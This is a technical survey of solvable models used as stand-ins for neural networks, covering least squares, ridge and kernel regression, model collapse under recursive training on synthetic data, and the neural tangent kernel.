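# Solvable Models as Stand-ins for Neural Networks in the Theory of Learning and Misalignment

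## What a solvable model class is and what it replaces

A solvable model class is a family of models for which a formula or a small set of equations gives the result of training or its average error. Linear regression is the most familiar example. Machine learning theorists often use such models as stand-ins for neural networks. When they cannot work out what a network will learn, they solve a simpler model and draw conclusions about the network from it. This approach comes from theoretical physics, where much work uses solvable synthetic models, as Zdeborová notes in *Understanding machine learning via solvable models*. AI safety researchers also use it to study what happens to a model that learns from its own output, a weaker supervisor or a flawed reward.

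### Networks and the equations of training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. A small network with one hidden layer of m neurons computes

f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘ max(0, wₘ·x + bₘ).

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This operation, max(0, ·) or ReLU, makes the network nonlinear. Without it, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Training requires labeled inputs and a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. A common loss is the average squared difference.

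Gradient descent lowers the loss L in small steps. At each step the computer finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest, the gradient ∇L, and moves all the weights θ a little the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old),

where η is the step size. As η shrinks and the number of steps grows to match, the sequence of weights approaches a smooth curve that obeys the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). This continuous-time limit is gradient flow, and most exact results about training concern it, because calculus handles a curve more easily than a sequence of jumps.

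Nothing in this procedure is secret. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that the architecture, the data, the objective and the update rule are all explicit, and that an experimenter can record every weight at every step. The obstacle in their account is complexity: the equations are "nonlinear, coupled, and high-dimensional". A toy case from Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, shows what the first two words mean. Suppose the correct answer is Sx for some number S, and let v stand for the average of x². A model with one weight, f(x) = θx, trains according to

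dθ/dt = v(S − θ).

Split the weight into a product of two, f(x) = abx, as if the network had two layers, and the equations become

da/dt = b v(S − ab) and db/dt = a v(S − ab).

In the one-weight model, the weight's speed depends only on how far it is from its final value, but in the two-layer model each weight's speed also depends on the size of the other weight, so the equations contain products of the unknowns. These two equations still have an exact solution because a² − b² stays constant during training. Nobody knows of an exact solution for a network with billions of weights and a ReLU in every neuron.

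No formula built from arithmetic and radicals gives a network's best weights for every data set, so one cannot in general skip the path of training and write them down directly. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) studies networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. It proves that deciding whether any weights bring the loss down to a given target is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many unknowns with integer coefficients has a real root. It also shows that for any algebraic number (a root of a one-variable polynomial with integer coefficients) there is a training set that the network can fit exactly only with weights that involve that number. Arithmetic and radicals cannot express the roots of many polynomials of degree five and above, so they cannot express the best weights for some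 of these training sets.

The theorem concerns exact fits in the worst case. Bertschinger and colleagues say that it leaves room for good heuristics, such as gradient descent. A network with more hidden neurons than data points can always fit all the data, provided no two points contradict each other. The theorem therefore explains why there is no general formula, but it does not show that networks are hard to train in practice.

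### Least squares and ridge regression

Linear regression does have a formula, and the derivation takes three lines. Put the n inputs, each a list of p numbers, into the rows of a matrix X, the labels into a vector y and the p weights into a vector β. The predictions are Xβ and the total squared error is ‖y − Xβ‖². Its gradient is −2Xᵀ(y − Xβ). Setting this to zero gives XᵀXβ = Xᵀy, and if XᵀX has an inverse,

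β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The squared error is a bowl-shaped function of β, so the one point where the gradient vanishes is the minimum. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖β‖² on the squared size of the weights. The gradient gains a term 2λβ, and the same steps lead to

β̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. As Hastie (2020) explains in *Ridge Regularization*, the extra λ raises every eigenvalue of XᵀX by the same amount, which guarantees an inverse. The price is an estimate biased towards zero, though one that varies less from sample to sample.

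We can fit a linear model with one weight and no intercept to two data points, with inputs 1 and 2 and labels 1 and 3. Here XᵀX = 1² + 2² = 5 and Xᵀy = 1·1 + 2·3 = 7, so the least-squares weight is 7/5 = 1.4 and the predictions are 1.4 and 2.8. A ridge penalty of λ = 1 reduces the weight to 7/(5 + 1), about 1.17, and λ = 5 reduces it to 7/(5 + 5) = 0.7, half the unpenalised value.

Least squares has no unique solution when the weights outnumber the data points, a case covered in standard textbooks such as Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer's *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). Take one data point with two input features, 1 and 2, and the label 5. Any pair of weights with β₁ + 2β₂ = 5 fits it perfectly, including (1, 2) and (5, 0). The least-squares formula fails because XᵀX has no inverse. Ridge regression still gives a single answer, (1, 2) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ). As λ shrinks to zero, this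 approaches (1, 2), the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. A neural network with more weights than training examples also has many perfect fits, and which one training selects depends on its inductive bias.

### Four meanings of "solution"

Theorists call a model solved when they have any one of four different kinds of result. An argument that uses the model as a stand-in for a neural network can carry over to the network only what the model's solution contains.

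The least-squares and ridge formulas take a particular data set and return the weights that training ends with.

A formula for the path of training says where the weights are at every moment on the way. For least squares Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, write it as

β(t) = (XᵀX)⁺(I − exp(−tXᵀX/n))Xᵀy

for gradient flow that starts from zero weights, where ⁺ marks a generalised inverse that exists even when the ordinary one does not. With the two data points above it reduces to β(t) = 1.4(1 − e^(−2.5t)), a quick start followed by an ever slower approach to 1.4. From this formula Ali and colleagues could prove something about stopping early, a common trick in training networks. The average squared error of the weights at time t is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty n/t, so stopping early acts much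 like a penalty on large weights.

The path also determines which zero-loss solution training reaches, which the formula for the end point leaves open. In the example with one data point and two weights, gradient flow from (0, 0) moves in a straight line to (1, 2). From (5, 0) it does not move, because the loss is already zero there.

The two-layer model f(x) = abx follows a different path, which Nam and colleagues give as an S-curve. On the same two data points, with both weights starting at 0.1, the product ab is only 0.04 at time 0.2, when the one-weight model is already at 0.55. By time 1.2 the two-layer model is slightly ahead, at 1.36 against 1.33. Both finish at 1.4, so someone who knew only the trained function couldn't tell the two paths apart.

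A third kind of result is an equation for the average test error in a large-size limit. If the labels in the two-point example come from a true slope plus random noise of variance σ², the squared error of the least-squares slope, averaged over the noise, is σ²/5. With many weights, the exact expression has one term for each eigenvalue of XᵀX, so it depends on the particular data set. But if the number of data points and the number of weights grow together at a fixed ratio, and the inputs are random in a suitable way, the eigenvalues settle into a known distribution, the Marchenko–Pastur law. The error then no longer depends on the particular data set, and a formula gives it in terms of the ratio of weights to data, the noise and the strength of the penalty. This formula predicts the average error very well but does not give the value of any individual weight.

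Finally, a theorist may be able to describe the optimum without knowing how training gets there, or whether it does. The main example comes from reward training, in which a language model's designers score its answers and penalise it for departing from a reference policy, the model as it was before. With the usual penalty, the best possible policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

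π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/k),

where π_ref(y) is the reference policy's probability for the answer, r(y) its reward and k the strength of the penalty. No weights appear in this expression, and neither does time. For linear regression the gap between optimum and outcome hardly matters, since gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss reaches the bottom. The loss of a deep network has many flat stretches and saddle points, and Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, report that the theory of why training copes with them so well is still incomplete. A conclusion about the optimal policy therefore reaches the trained policy only with a further premise, that training comes close to the optimum.

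### Linear in the data or linear in the weights

Most solvable classes get their formulas from linearity, but they differ in what the model is linear in. Simon and colleagues separate two cases. The first removes every nonlinearity from the network, leaving a deep linear network, f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x, which applies a product of weight matrices to the input. This network can represent only linear functions of x, as in linear regression, but because it multiplies the weights together, training still has the coupling seen in the two-layer model above.

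Linearisation in the weights keeps the nonlinear response to the data. It replaces the network by its first-order approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Linearising f(x) = abx around its starting weights a₀ and b₀ drops the term (a − a₀)(b − b₀)x, which is negligible as long as both weights stay near those values. The gradients ∇f(x; θ₀) become fixed features of the input, and training becomes linear regression on them. The solution is a kernel regression, the usual stand-in for very wide networks. Because the features never change, a linearised network cannot show feature learning.

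Other classes make different compromises. A random-feature model leaves its first layer at random values and trains only the last. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its mean prediction after conditioning on data is the same as that of kernel ridge regression. In a teacher–student model, the teacher is a network or fixed function that labels random inputs, usually Gaussian, and a student network learns from those labels. If the teacher depends on only a few directions in the input, the model is called a multi-index model. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) also lists narrow networks and shallow networks with a quadratic activation as tractable, and reports that the best random-feature and kernel models do worse than an optimally trained network, even when they have more parameters.

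| Model class | What is linear in what | Kind of solution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and ridge regression | Output linear in both weights and inputs | Trained weights; path; average test error in a large-size limit |
| Kernels and Gaussian processes | Output linear in the weights on fixed features, nonlinear in the inputs | Trained predictor; path; average test error in a large-size limit |
| Random-feature models | Output linear in the last-layer weights only, nonlinear in the inputs | Trained last layer; path; average test error in a large-size limit |
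| Deep linear networks | Output linear in the inputs, nonlinear in the weights | Path, for special starting weights and input distributions |
| Teacher–student models with Gaussian inputs | Usually neither | Average test error, or a few summary quantities during training, in a large-size limit |
| Optimal reward-trained policy | Log-probability of an answer linear in its reward | Description of the optimum only |

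### The form of a stand-in argument

An argument from a solvable model to a network has four steps. The theorist solves the simple model algebraically, names a property that the model and the network supposedly share, uses that property to transfer the conclusion to the network, and then checks the conclusion on a trained network. Most of the risk is in the second step, because the network may not share the property.

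Nam and colleagues offer an unusually complete example. They study emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability as a language model grows or trains for longer. They solve a two-layer linear model and obtain the S-curve, a long delay followed by an abrupt rise. Like any network with layers, the model has some form of what they call dynamical feedback, the tendency of each layer's size to set how fast the others learn. They conclude from the model that a network should acquire separate skills one after another, the most frequent first.

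To check the solvable model, they use earlier work by Nam and co-authors, who trained a two-layer ReLU network on many small puzzles at once. Each puzzle asked whether an odd number of certain bits were on, and some puzzles came up far more often than others. The solvable model, calibrated on the first puzzle alone, matched the network's learning curves for the later ones as training time, data and network size varied.

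That is a real prediction, and it came true. But the solvable model received each skill as a ready-made feature, while the network had to discover it. The experimenters had also built the task out of separate skills with known frequencies. Nam and colleagues argue that learning in stages makes the ready-made features a fair approximation. Their argument suits this network on this task, but nobody has a comparable list of skills for a language model. They also concede that some phenomena may need the nonlinearity their models leave out.

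Theorists have two main ways to justify applying a solvable model's results to a neural network. They can prove that the network stays close to the model under stated conditions, as they have for linearised networks in the limit of very large width. Readers can then check whether a given network meets those conditions. Or theorists can argue, as Nam and colleagues do, that the same mechanism is at work in both. This argument can cover more cases, but it is harder to make precise.

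A solvable model can also show that a phenomenon does not depend on a particular feature of neural networks. Lavie and colleagues fit polynomials to noisy samples of a smooth curve by least squares. As they add terms, the test error first falls, then climbs to a peak where the number of weights equals the number of data points, and then falls again. Deep networks show the same pattern, called "double descent", but depth is not necessary for it because it also occurs in plain regression. This does not establish that the cause is the same in both. To connect the two, Lavie and colleagues turn to the limit of infinite width, where training a network becomes a form of regression, though they note that networks in practice often operate far from this limit.

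### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues make the fullest recent case for working this way. They argue that a theory of deep learning is taking shape and propose calling it learning mechanics, after classical and statistical mechanics. Solvable models are the first of their five lines of evidence. The others are limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of training settings such as the step size, and regularities that recur across very different networks.

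Researchers have compared deep linear networks, kernel regression and multi-index models with the harmonic oscillator, the hydrogen atom and the Ising model of magnetism. The harmonic oscillator is a mass on a spring whose force is proportional to displacement, so the mass moves in an exact sine wave. Few real objects are ideal springs, but physicists use the oscillator throughout physics to build intuition.

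The paper's comparison with the harmonic oscillator is a good one and can be taken further. The oscillator applies so widely because almost any smooth energy curve looks like a parabola near a stable resting point, so small vibrations of almost anything follow the same equation. A linearised network is justified in a similar way while its weights stay near their starting values. A deep linear network lacks this justification, because removing every nonlinearity is a large change. It is closer to the hydrogen atom, which physicists solve exactly and whose orbitals they then use, with care, to think about heavier atoms. Nam and colleagues suggest future research that treats the nonlinearity as a small correction to a linear model.

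Some of the programme's predictions have come true. Theory accurately predicts a linearised network's test error on a given task from the network's kernel and the structure of the data. Engineers have also learned from analysis of the infinite-width limit how to tune the step size on a small network and reuse it on a much larger one, avoiding expensive trials. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the limit does not fully explain how well this works, since real networks are far narrower than the theory assumes.

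The paper also acknowledges the limits of solvable models. Linearised networks miss feature learning, so they often overstate how much data a real network needs. They also avoid the difficulties of a loss that is not bowl-shaped. Models that are nonlinear in both data and weights exist, but each captures only part of the behaviour, and finding a general one is first on the paper's list of open problems. The paper responds to the objection that decades of work have produced no theory by arguing that the systems worth explaining are recent and easy to measure, and that many more people now study them. This is a reason to expect faster progress, but not yet evidence that the progress will extend to large language models, which the paper itself calls a heavy lift.

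Simon and colleagues count firmer foundations for AI safety among the programme's aims, but they concede that a model's capabilities, personality and goals belong to a separate level of study, which they liken to psychology. Learning mechanics, which corresponds to physics in this scheme, is the level farthest from psychology. The successful solvable models have predicted learning curves and test errors, so a theorist who uses one to predict a network's goals has to show how those quantities are connected to goals.

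## Linear regression and models trained on their own output

Language models now write some of the text on the web, and their developers collect web text to train the next generation. If each generation learns from the output of the last, mistakes could build up until the models become useless. Researchers have analyzed this problem, called model collapse, in most detail for linear regression, where the outcome depends mainly on whether the old data is kept. The error grows without limit if each generation's output replaces the training set, but stays bounded if the output is added to the existing data.

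### The experiments that raised the alarm

Shumailov and colleagues made the term "model collapse" famous with a 2023 preprint and a 2024 paper in *Nature*. In one experiment they fine-tuned OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text from the one before. They tracked perplexity on real text, which measures how poorly a model predicts that text. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first generation's. Later generations also produced text that the original model would never have produced.

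The same work solves a simple case in which a Gaussian is fitted to n data points, n new points are drawn from it, a new Gaussian is fitted to those, and the process repeats. The variance shrinks towards zero, so rare values vanish, and the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this growth not to the shrinking variance but to the mean, which takes a random step at every refit with nothing to pull it back to its original value.

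Their wider complaint is about the word "collapse", for which they count eight definitions in 28 papers. These include test error that grows without bound, any rise at all over training on real data, the loss of rare cases, and a change in how fast extra data reduce the error. With so many definitions, two groups can disagree about a single graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on real faces plus a growing stock of generated ones. Its error score doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising, and they called that collapse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, reserve the word for unbounded growth and cite the same graph as evidence that collapse did not happen. (Schaeffer, an author of both papers, is not a neutral referee here.)

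### Replacing data and accumulating them

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, moved the question to linear regression. In the simplest version each input x is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and a true weight vector w* produces the real labels, with noise ε of variance σ²:

y = x·w* + ε.

The first model is the least-squares fit to T real examples, where T exceeds d by at least 2. Write the inputs as the matrix X and the noise as the vector E₁. Then

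ŵ₁ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(Xw* + E₁) = w* + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀE₁.

This model now labels a data set for its successor. It computes a prediction for each input and adds fresh noise of variance σ², roughly as a language model picks its next word at random instead of always taking the likeliest. The second model trains on these labels alone, and the same algebra gives

ŵ₂ = ŵ₁ + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀE₂.

The second fit cannot separate the first model's error from the truth using the labels alone, so it reproduces that error in full and adds an error of its own.

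The test error here is the average squared gap between a model's prediction and the true value x·w*, which equals the average squared length of ŵ − w*. Because the noise vectors are independent, their cross terms average to zero and their squared sizes add. Each contributes σ² times the average trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹, and for Gaussian inputs that average is d/(T − d − 1). After n fits, counting the first one on real data,

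E_replace = n · σ²d/(T − d − 1).

Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked what happens if nobody deletes anything. Their nth model trains on n batches of labels, one real and the rest synthetic, all for the same inputs. Least squares on the stacked batches returns the average of the n separate fits. The first n − 1 of those average to the previous model ŵₙ₋₁, and the newest batch alone would give ŵₙ₋₁ + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀEₙ. Hence

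ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + (1/n)(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀEₙ.

The new noise enters at 1/n of its former strength and adds 1/n² as much squared error:

E_accumulate = σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645.

With d = 100 features, T = 1,101 examples and noise variance 1, the common factor is 100/1,000 = 0.1. After ten fits, the error is 1.0 if new data replace the old and about 0.155 if the data accumulate. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider an intermediate scheme, which discards the old data but makes each new synthetic batch as large as the accumulated set would have been. The 1/n² terms become 1/n, so the error grows logarithmically with the number of fits.

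| Number of fits | Replace | Replace, with growing batches | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.163 |

The two papers count generations differently. For Dohmatob and colleagues, n is the number of synthetic generations before the final fit, so n = 10 means eleven fits and an error of 1.1. They also draw fresh inputs for every generation. Fresh inputs make no difference under replacement as long as examples outnumber features. Under accumulation, they lower the error after ten fits slightly, to about 0.152.

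An error of 1.0 is large if the true weights have squared length 1, because a model that always predicts zero does no worse. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest a stronger ridge penalty as a remedy. They warn that a penalty tuned for real labels can fail so badly on synthetic ones that test error rises as the data set grows.

Accumulating data helps less than it may appear from the last column. The error never falls below 0.1, the error of the first fit, because the synthetic labels contain no information about w* that the first batch lacked. The error in that column still rises, so it counts as collapse if collapse is defined as any increase in error.

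A model can also degrade without any label noise. When features outnumber examples, the perfect fit with the smallest weights recovers only the part of w* that lies in directions the inputs span. If each generation gets new inputs, each loses another part of w*. With half as many examples as features, each generation halves the squared length of the weights, leaving less than a thousandth after ten generations. If all generations share the same inputs, there is no further loss after the first generation.

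Schaeffer and colleagues argue that nobody deletes the whole training set after each model, and that the most alarming predictions assume developers do. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. This growth makes the accumulation column the more plausible description of real developers, though larger totals do not prove that Meta kept the old data.

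### Mixtures of real and synthetic data

Later papers studied what happens when a fixed share of the training data is synthetic. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) assumes that real labels follow the weights w* and synthetic labels follow w* + δ, where δ is a fixed mismatch. The paper uses random matrix theory to derive the full test error, but a short argument gives the main term. If a share p of the data is synthetic, least squares converges to w* + pδ as the amount of data grows. For independent inputs, the error at this limit is p²‖δ‖², which more data at the same mixture cannot reduce.

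Even 1% of synthetic data is enough to create a floor on the error. This floor is one ten-thousandth of the squared mismatch at 1% synthetic data and a quarter of it at 50%. The collapse is "strong" in the sense that more data eventually stop reducing the error, however small the remaining error is.

This result is compatible with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose synthetic share approaches 100% without collapse, because δ behaves differently in the two setups. In theirs, the synthetic labels come from a model fitted to T real examples, and its error shrinks as T grows. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the mismatch stays the same no matter how much data is added. Developers can tell which result applies by checking whether the model that generates their synthetic data is improving.

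The order of the training examples also matters. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) replaces the formula for the final weights with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after every example and here uses each example once. If real and synthetic examples arrive in random order, an error floor of order p²‖δ‖² remains. If all the synthetic examples come first, the floor disappears, even at the same p, because enough updates on real examples move the weights towards w* and erase the mismatch. Training on synthetic data first can even help by providing a better starting point than zero, provided that the advantage lasts through the updates on real data.

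Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, take the case of more features than examples. Every generation trains on fresh real labels with weight w and on the previous model's labels with weight 1 − w. Measure the noise part of the error, v, in units of its value for a single fit to real labels. Each generation then obeys

v_new = w² + (1 − w)²(1 + v_old),

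and v settles at (w² + (1 − w)²)/(w(2 − w)). This is smallest at w ≈ 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, where it also happens to equal 0.618.

So the best mixture has 38% less noise error than fresh real labels alone. The gain arises because the previous model preserves some information from earlier real labels, which this procedure discards. Keeping the old labels and averaging them would reduce the error further. When no fresh labels arrive after the first batch, Garg and colleagues find that the best weight on synthetic labels is zero. With a ridge penalty, the best weight on real labels lies between one half and one in the cases they solve.

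The results so far concern a single chain of models, each trained on output from earlier ones. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) extends the regression setting to many models that train on one another's output. If the models are of comparable quality, whether a given model collapses depends only on its position in the network of which models train on which others' output.

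### What happened in language and image models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested their prediction on three kinds of generative model. For one of these, they trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each generation of models then generated a new data set of the same size. Test loss rose with every generation for all the models they tried when the new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the new data were added to the old. Under the intermediate scheme, the models degraded more slowly than under replacement, as the table above suggests.

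The results of the other two tests were less clear-cut. A diffusion model (one that generates data by removing noise step by step) learned the shapes of molecules. Under replacement, it got much worse in the first generation trained on synthetic data and then barely changed. Under accumulation, its loss stayed roughly constant. A variational autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them, learned to generate faces. Under replacement, it ended up producing a single face. Under accumulation, it still declined, but more slowly, and lost details such as glasses.

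Linear regression predicted the ranking of the schemes correctly every time, a success for so simple a model, but it predicted the shapes of the curves less well. Under replacement, it predicts that loss climbs steadily, but the diffusion model's loss jumped once and then stopped rising, and the loss of Shumailov and colleagues' OPT-125M models levelled off. Under accumulation, it predicts a small rise and then a plateau, but the language models' loss sometimes fell and the face model's kept rising. TinyStories is also an odd choice of "real" data, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories.

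A more fundamental discrepancy concerns the effect of randomness in the synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled text at two temperatures, settings that control how random a language model's choices are, and replacement did more damage at the lower, less random temperature. In the regression, by contrast, less noise in the synthetic labels means a smaller error per generation, and with no noise and enough data every generation reproduces the first exactly. The results probably differ because a low temperature also distorts the text, making common phrases more common and rare ones rarer. The label noise in the regression doesn't cause this kind of distortion.

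### Why a linear model resembles a network at all

Neural networks are not linear, so even linear regression's partial success as a stand-in for them needs explaining. One piece of evidence that the two behave alike is double descent, in which test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. It occurs in both plain regression and deep networks.

In linear regression, the peak comes from magnified label noise. Let γ be the number of weights per data point, and let the noise variance and the squared length of the true weights both be 1. For large models with independent inputs, the test error is γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1. When γ is above 1, the perfect fit with the smallest weights has test error 1/(γ − 1) + 1 − 1/γ. The error is therefore 0.11 at γ = 0.1, 9 at γ = 0.9, 10.1 at γ = 1.1 and 1.5 at γ = 2. Near γ = 1, the model has barely enough weights to pass through every noisy label.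 XᵀX then has eigenvalues close to zero, and dividing by them magnifies the noise. Past the peak there are many perfect fits, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise over many of them. This example lacks the first fall in error because even the smallest model has every feature that the labels depend on. That fall appears when small models lack some of those features.

Double descent is also relevant to model collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* uses a random-feature model to represent a network of adjustable size. When the synthetic data are poor, larger models degrade more, until they are large enough to fit all their training data. Beyond that size, the trend can reverse. The paper reports that experiments with GPT-2 language models and small image networks support the theory.

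A second reason for the resemblance is Gaussian equivalence. The formulas above assume Gaussian inputs, and neither photographs nor the features inside a network are close to Gaussian. But under certain conditions, replacing the real features with Gaussian ones that have the same covariance (the same variances and pairwise correlations) gives the same test error. Part of this is elementary. If the features have mean zero and the labels are linear in them, the test error of a weight vector w is (w − w*)ᵀΣ(w − w*), which depends on the features only through their covariance matrix Σ. The harder part concerns training. With very many features, each of small influence, the eigenvalues of XᵀX settle into a pattern that also depends only on the covariance, much as sums of many independent numbers approach a bell curve whatever the numbers are.

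Garg and colleagues prove a result of this type for inputs that are mixtures of independent random numbers. These numbers need not be Gaussian, but they must not take extreme values too often. The features of a trained network might not have this form. For the extension to kernels, Dohmatob and colleagues assume Gaussian features, so their test on images of handwritten digits, whose features are not Gaussian, is informative. In that test, more data eventually stopped reducing the test error when the labels were synthetic, as predicted.

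Neither reason explains why a network that changes its features during training should behave like a regression. Vaintrob offers a tentative answer in *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model of generalization*. He makes four assumptions:

- Inside a network, information divides into many features, each occupying a space of few dimensions.
- Within such a space the data lie on a fairly smooth surface, which looks flat from close up.
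- The function to be learned is roughly linear over short distances.
- Many weight updates noticeably affect only a small cluster of similar examples, such as the ones that teach a language model to complete "Barack" with "Obama".

If all four hold, each such update works on a small, nearly linear problem, and part of learning amounts to many small regressions.

Vaintrob calls this a "hot take" and is not confident that it is correct. He also notes that the good record of linear regression comes mostly from comparisons with fairly shallow networks. His one prediction is that a collection of regressions at coarser and finer scales should describe a network better than any single one. A commenter objects that regression suits data from one Gaussian and does not describe the mixtures of Gaussians that layered structure produces.

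If Vaintrob is right, the calculation for model collapse should hold separately in each small region of the data, using that region's own number of examples. A region with 100 features would gain 0.1 in error per replacement if it had 1,101 examples, but 1.0 if it had only 201. Rare kinds of data would then degrade first, as people who worry about losing rare cases expect. Nobody appears to have tested this in a network.

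### Features, loss and inputs

The regression results rest on three assumptions that a generative network may violate. One is that the features stay fixed. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies a procedure that first selects the features most strongly correlated with the labels and then fits a model to them. After several generations of synthetic labels, the procedure can discard features that matter, and no later fit can recover them. Zhang and Chen observed this in a data set of 71 samples with 4,088 gene measurements each. Accumulating data helps only if the pooled labels still rank the relevant features above the irrelevant ones. A network learns its features rather than selecting them from a list, but both processes depend on the labels, so bounded error with fixed features does not guarantee bounded error with learned ones.

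The second simplification is squared error, which makes the noise from each generation easy to add up and goes with a noise variance that the theorist sets rather than one the model learns. A language model learns a whole probability distribution, including how varied its output should be, and that variety can shrink from one generation to the next. It shrinks in the Gaussian example of Shumailov and colleagues, where each fit estimates the variance anew, but it cannot shrink in the regression, where every generation adds noise of the same size. This gap is serious because Schaeffer and colleagues, who dismiss most talk of catastrophe, still regard the loss of diversity and of rare data as a real threat.

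The third assumption, which all these regressions share, is that the inputs keep the distribution of the real data and only the labels come from a model. When a language model trains on generated text, the inputs drift along with the labels, because the input for predicting each word is the text before it. Li and Zou defend the assumption for a narrower case, in which a teacher model labels a large pool of real, unlabelled data for a student. Regression matches that practice more closely than it matches training on web text that is increasingly machine-written.

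## Kernel regression as a stand-in for very wide networks

Many functions can fit the same few examples, and a network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a post from a 2022 training programme for AI alignment researchers, illustrates this with an agent trained to reach a coin that always lies at the end of a level. If someone then moves the coin, the agent may head for the coin or for its old location, because both goals fit the training data equally well.

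Under a suitable scaling, training an infinitely wide network gives the same result as kernel regression, and a theorist can compute from the kernel which functions need few examples to learn and which need many. For very wide networks, this is a better measure of simplicity than program length, which is the wrong measure for predicting which functions training favours. For example, a very short program can check whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, but this function, called parity, is hard for networks to learn.

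### From a linearised network to kernel regression

A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from the labels of the training inputs, usually giving the most weight to the training inputs most similar to the new one. For a linearised network, the kernel is derived from the training equations.

Take half the total squared error as the loss. Gradient flow on examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ moves the weights at the rate

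dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ),

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output at x with respect to the weights. The output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dθ/dt, so

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave this kernel its name, usually shortened to NTK. An error on one training example changes the output at x in proportion to the kernel between that example's input and x.

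This equation holds for any network under gradient flow, but K usually changes as the weights move. Linearising the network fixes the gradients at their starting values, which makes K constant and the equation solvable. Let K(X, X) be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and K(x, X) the row of values between x and each of them. The training errors r obey dr/dt = −K(X, X)r, so r(t) = exp(−K(X, X)t) r(0). If K(X, X) has an inverse, the errors shrink to zero. Adding up the changes at x over all time gives

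f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the output before training. When f₀ is zero, this is kernel ridge regression in the limit of a vanishing penalty.

The formula gives a definite answer in a toy version of the coin problem. Let c(x) be 1 if the coin lies to the right and −1 if it lies to the left, and let e(x) do the same for the end of the level. Suppose that the kernel is μ₁c(x)c(x′) + μ₂e(x)e(x′), and that the only training example has c = e = 1 and the label 1. The prediction is then

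f(x) = (μ₁c(x) + μ₂e(x))/(μ₁ + μ₂).

With μ₁ = 3 and μ₂ = 1, the coin gets three quarters of the weight and the end of the level gets one quarter. Here kernel regression mixes the two rules in proportion to their strengths in the kernel, and more examples of the same ambiguous kind would not change the mixture.

### Why width freezes the kernel

The two-weight model f(x) = abx from the first section shows how much a kernel can change. The model's gradient with respect to (a, b) is (bx, ax), so K(x, x′) = (a² + b²)xx′. When both weights start at 0.1 and their product ends at 1.4, the kernel grows from 0.02xx′ to 2.8xx′, a factor of 140.

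In a wide network each weight has to move much less. Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, random starting weights of size about 1, and a factor 1/√m in front of the sum over neurons. At the start the neurons' contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, which leaves an output of ordinary size. During training the neurons can all move in helpful directions, and then their effects add up. If each neuron changes by about 1/√m, the output changes by about

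m · (1/√m) · (1/√m) = 1.

A network with 10,000 neurons can fit the labels by changing each neuron by only about a hundredth. The kernel is an average over neurons, so it barely changes either. The law of large numbers also makes that average almost the same for every random draw of the starting weights. At infinite width, the kernel is therefore known before training and stays constant throughout.

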